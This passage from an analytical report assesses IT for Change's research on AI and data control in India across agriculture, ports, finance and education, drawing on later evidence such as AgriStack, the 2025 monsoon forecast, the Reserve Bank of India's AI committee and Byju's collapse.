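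Two policy briefs for the G20's network of think tanks followed in June 2024, according to IT for Change's *Assessing the AI Moment from a Global South Perspective*. One describes limited computing power as the constraint on AI development and calls for G20 guidelines on governing computing power. The other, written with Data Privacy Brasil, returns to data enclosure and identifies trade-secret law, which companies have stretched to cover data, as the legal instrument behind it. Trade-secret law is a more practical target than a rule of origin, because a country can change its own law without first settling where data comes from.

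Since then the group has argued for "Local AI", meaning energy-efficient computing, fair data governance and innovation led by communities. It has also addressed the pay and conditions of workers who prepare training data. In autumn 2025 it held a conference in Bengaluru with FES, and the participants' commitments became a "New Deal" for AI. Its four headings are dignified work, diversified economies, pluralistic knowledge societies and planetary flourishing. IT for Change now describes its concern as "development sovereignty", a broader aim than control of data.

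## What the four sector studies found

IT for Change's four sector papers describe industries and propose safeguards, so they do not properly test the claim that control of data determines who gains from AI. The papers on farming and ports still contain some relevant evidence, because they draw on conversations with people in those industries. The papers on finance and education deal more with risk and policy.

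### Farmers who would not pay for advice

Gurumurthy and Bharthur wrote the agriculture paper as a scoping study, an overview of a subject done before any measurement. Their interviews included four start-ups, enough to learn how such businesses make money. But the start-ups were describing themselves, and interviews can't establish whether their customers' harvests or incomes improved.

The start-ups sold mainly to traders and retailers because farmers would not pay. Tax was part of the problem, raising the price of one sensor service from 90 to 140 rupees. The average Indian farm covered only about 1.1 hectares at the 2015–16 agricultural census, so most farmers have a small harvest from which to recover such a cost, and they have to pay before they know whether the advice is any good.

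It matters who buys a forecast. Suppose a model predicts a large onion harvest in a district. A trader who buys the forecast can wait for the price to fall, while a grower who hasn't seen it may turn down a good early offer. The trader profits from data that came from the growers' fields. This fits the lead paper's claim rather well, except that nobody kept the forecast from the grower, and the trader had it because he or she could afford it.

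Gurumurthy and Bharthur describe a way around the farmers' reluctance. A platform sells seed worth 100 rupees for 80 and takes part of the saving as a fee for advice. If the fee is 8 rupees, the farmer pays 88, saves 12, and gets no separate bill for the advice.

The 20-rupee saving doesn't depend on data. It could come from buying in bulk and bypassing the village dealer, which a cooperative could manage on paper. Data becomes important later, when the platform has records of what thousands of farmers sow and can recommend the seed that earns it the most. If the dealer has closed by then, the platform might raise the total to 98 rupees. The farmer would still pay slightly less than before, but the company would keep 18 of the 20 rupees saved. The example shows how a platform could take most of a gain without making anyone poorer, but it is not evidence that any platform has done so.

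Fasal, a Bengaluru company that puts sensors in fields and orchards, shared ownership of the data with farmers. Companies therefore have a choice about whether to enclose data, and at least one thought it didn't need to. It is less clear how much the farmers gained, because one grower can do little with a season of moisture readings from a single orchard, and owning those readings does not give the grower the model that Fasal trains on all the farmers' data. A farmers' group that pooled its members' readings would be in a much better position.

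The study contains more evidence of missing public data and weak demand than of corporate enclosure. Companies had to collect their own data, and few farmers wanted to buy the resulting service, so they did not yet have much market power. However, the first company to take soil readings where no public ones exist holds the only copy, so a gap in public data can turn into enclosure once the service finds customers.

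### What public farm data has changed

India has since tried to fill the gap with AgriStack, a set of linked government databases that gives each farmer a digital identity tied to land records, crops and benefits. The government had issued 116.4 million of these IDs by 30 November 2026, according to IANS's *India creates 11.64 crore farmer IDs ahead of target under AgriStack* (2026), up from 76.3 million a year earlier. A crop survey covered more than 369 million plots in 676 districts. Business Standard's *AgriStack DPI to plug gaps in data collection system, says government* (2026) reported that the government expects AgriStack to fix weaknesses in its farm data collection.

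The best evidence on farmers' demand for advice comes from a monsoon forecast. In 2025 the government texted 38.8 million farmers in 13 states to tell them when the rains would probably reach their area. The forecasters combined two AI weather models with 125 years of Indian rainfall records. In follow-up surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026), a paper from the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. Changing planting decisions doesn't necessarily increase the harvest, and the government was reporting on its own project. But the response suggests that price and trust, more than lack of interest, kept farmers from buying advice in 2019.

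The forecast also counts against a strong version of the enclosure argument. One of its two weather models, NeuralGCM, was Google's but had been released openly, and the other came from a European public agency. The rainfall records belonged to the state, and farmers did not have to give a platform anything to receive the forecast.

Paid services have grown more slowly. The Press Information Bureau praises Farm Again, a Tamil Nadu start-up whose sensors control irrigation, and describes a coconut grower whose yields doubled. Farm Again's equipment costs 250,000 rupees, compared with 2.5 million for imported alternatives, but that is still far more than most smallholders can afford. The company has reached just over 3,500 farmers, or roughly one for every 11,000 who received the monsoon message. A government-backed guide to farm AI, published in October 2025, still lists scattered data and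 high prices among the main obstacles.

Public data creates its own problem, because a farmer missing from the records may lose help that used to come through a local official. Shagun (2026), in *Digitisation rush*, reports that in Madhya Pradesh, password checks and algorithms that assign ownership and allocate fertiliser have caused misery for many farmers. Most farmers in India are landless, tenants or smallholders, and only about a quarter of the IDs issued by November 2025 belonged to women. Ramachandran (2026), in the same magazine series, describes AgriStack as an intermediary layer in Indian agriculture and asks how tenants and women farmers can get fair access to it.

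Consent is also disputed. In *Farmer As Data Point*, JP and Saha (2026) argue that AgriStack falls short of the consent requirements in India's data protection law. They object to the state, which here has the role that Gurumurthy and Bharthur feared companies would have. A tenant missing from the land record faces much the same difficulty whether a ministry or a seed company runs the database.

### Fewer people at the port gate

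For the ports study, Gurumurthy and Bharthur used interviews, focus groups and a site visit at Jawaharlal Nehru Port, a large container port across the harbour from Mumbai. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a global federation of unions, helped with the research. These methods are good for learning how work has changed, but one port can't represent every port on the coast, and predictions from people who fear for their jobs are not neutral.

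The clearest change was at the gate, where crews fell from four people to one. Cameras and radio tags can read the truck and container numbers that clerks used to copy by hand, so one person can oversee the whole check. Workers put job losses at 40 to 50 per cent over 15 years. Losses of this size don't require mass dismissals. If workers' ages are evenly spread and a career lasts 30 years, a port that stops replacing retirees will lose half its workforce in 15 years.

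AI played only a small part in the loss of dock work. Containers mattered most, because one crane can lift in minutes what a gang of men once carried piece by piece. Jawaharlal Nehru Port, which opened in 1989, was designed for containers, and employment at Indian ports was falling long before anyone there talked about AI. Even the radio tag at the gate is ordinary automation that does not learn from data.

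Two changes in government policy also reduced the work available. Before the national goods and services tax took effect in July 2017, companies kept warehouses in many states to avoid tax on sales across state borders. Afterwards, they could use fewer, larger ones. Under direct port delivery, a customs scheme, importers collect containers straight from the terminal, so the freight stations outside the port have less to store and unpack. Both changes would have eliminated jobs even without AI, and the study cannot separate the losses by cause.

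Control of data is more clearly an issue in the treatment of people who still have work. Tracking software set penalties for workers. Anyone who wants to dispute a penalty needs the log of what happened, perhaps to show that a queue at the gate caused the delay, but whoever imposed the penalty usually holds the log. Data gives one side power over the other here, though on a much smaller scale than in the global value chains in the lead paper.

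The problem with the gate passes was too little data. Gurumurthy and Bharthur found that paper passes helped keep hiring casual. A paper pass leaves little lasting record of how long someone has worked at the port, which would make it hard to claim a regular employee's rights. A digital record could help if the worker can get a copy. India's new labour codes, in force since 21 November 2025, address the lack of records more simply by requiring employers to give every worker a letter of appointment.

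Workers also reported benefits from digitalisation, so their complaint was not against the technology itself. Terminal operators keep the savings on wages because they hold long contracts for the quays and cranes. A rival with a perfect copy of their data would still have nowhere to unload a ship. Ports therefore give the least support of the four industries to the idea that control of data decides who gains.

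Officials and unions still discuss port digitisation in different terms. In *Digitisation of Port Operations* (2024), a parliamentary answer from the Ministry of Ports, Shipping and Waterways, the minister promised higher productivity, lower costs and faster turnaround. The minister did not mention jobs, though the question had been about efficiency. The ITF's *Dockers' Future of Work Toolkit* (2025) covers how automation affects women and port communities, and gives examples of union bargaining. It also has a section on port security and digital sovereignty, so dockers' unions now use some of the language of data control too.

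### Who gets credit and insurance

In the finance paper, Vipra worries mainly that AI will exclude people from credit and insurance, and looks to regulators to prevent it. Lenders usually judge applicants by how they repaid earlier loans, which leaves out anyone who has never had one. Newer models can use other records, such as phone bills and shop payments. A street vendor who always pays the phone bill might get a first loan this way, but another might be refused because people in the same neighbourhood tend to default, and would probably never find out why.

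In insurance, exclusion can happen even when the model is accurate. Suppose 100 households insure against a loss of 10,000 rupees, and five of them suffer it in a normal year. Leaving out the insurer's costs, each household pays 500 rupees. Then the insurer uses a model to identify 20 households that account for three of the five losses. Their premium rises to 1,500 rupees, while the premium for the other 80 falls to 250. The households most in need of cover may now be unable to afford it.

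A bias audit might find nothing wrong here, which supports the lead paper's criticism of fairness rules. But sharing the data among insurers would not help the other 20 households either, because every insurer would then compete for the same 80. A limit on how far premiums may differ would protect those 20, whoever owned the data. Access to insurance therefore depends on the pricing rules, though control of data may well determine which insurer earns the most.

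Under India's crop insurance scheme, farmers pay 2 per cent of the insured sum for food crops and oilseeds sown in the monsoon season, and the government pays the rest of the premium. A better risk model can't price a farmer out, so AI affects the payout instead. According to the Press Information Bureau, nine states had adopted a system by January 2025 in which estimates from satellites and models count for at least 30 per cent of the yield assessment, and Madhya Pradesh had moved entirely to technology-based estimates. This should speed up claims, but if the model overestimates a village's harvest, its farmers will receive too little.

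Both Vipra and the agriculture paper warned about credit scoring, and farm lending now seems to be moving towards it. In Business Today's *'There should be a farm score'* (2026), Atul Chhura of Star Agribazaar, a company whose group stores farm produce, called for using a score in farm loans. This could help a grower who has good fields but no credit history, but it could also shut out tenants if the score relied on land records. AgriStack already helps farmers obtain the Kisan Credit Card, the main public scheme for farm loans, so a gap in a public database can affect someone's credit even if no company encloses data.

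The most important official response came in August 2025 from a committee of India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (2025). The committee thought that AI in many languages could bring financial services to millions of excluded people, but that without guardrails it could worsen existing risks and create new ones. Its concern was close to Vipra's, though it was more hopeful. Its survey of 612 regulated firms found that only about a fifth were using or developing AI, so much of the danger Vipra described in 2019 had yet to arise.

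According to Chambers' legal guide *Fintech 2026*, the committee's report contains seven principles and 26 recommendations. One principle is fairness and equity and another is innovation over restraint, which leaves open what a supervisor should do when a profitable model excludes poor applicants. The committee also proposed sector-wide data infrastructure and Indian-built financial models, which are closer to IT for Change's programme than anything in a typical ethics code. These proposals would help small lenders compete with large ones, but they would help excluded borrowers only if some lender then found it worthwhile to serve them.

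### School data and the teacher

In the education paper, Kasinathan is concerned with who owns school data and with the role of the teacher. A project in Andhra Pradesh at the time illustrates both concerns. The state used Microsoft software to predict which pupils would drop out, based on records such as marks, gender and school facilities. Suppose the software flags a 13-year-old girl. Her teacher may know that her family leaves every winter to cut sugar cane, which is not in the records. In that case, the girl needs a place in a hostel more than extra lessons.

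The list could be useful if it prompts officials to ask the teacher, but treating it as a diagnosis would reduce the teacher's job to carrying out the software's recommendations. A state could own every record and still use the predictions to overrule its teachers, so teachers' authority needs separate protection.

Ownership matters more for money and for the state's ability to change suppliers. Public schools produce the records, but a company that keeps the model trained on them can charge the state every year to use it. A contract that leaves both the data and the model with the education department would prevent this. Such a contract is far easier to arrange than a national data law because the state is the customer and can refuse to sign.

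In 2019 this was mostly preparation for the future, but IT for Change's doubts about schools' equipment are now dated. In the education ministry's school census for 2024–25, 93.6 per cent of schools had electricity, 64.7 per cent had computers and 63.5 per cent had internet access, up from about 22 per cent in 2019–20. A school with one computer in the head teacher's office counts towards the total, so pupils' own access is certainly lower. Still, a lack of internet access is no longer a good general reason to delay rules on school data.

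The history of Byju's, once India's most valuable education company, weakens the claim that data brings a lasting advantage. Byju's said that 150 million pupils had registered with it, which should have given it more intelligence capital than any rival in Indian schooling. Despite its records of how children learn, it entered insolvency proceedings in July 2024, after it had borrowed heavily and demand had fallen when schools reopened. The collapse made Kasinathan's question about ownership more pressing, since creditors of a failed company will look for anything they can sell, and pupils' records might be among its assets.

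Public ownership has not kept pupils' data safe either. DIKSHA, the government's platform for school lessons, became widely used during the pandemic. In January 2023, WIRED reported that an unprotected server had exposed data on more than a million teachers and nearly 600,000 pupils who used it.
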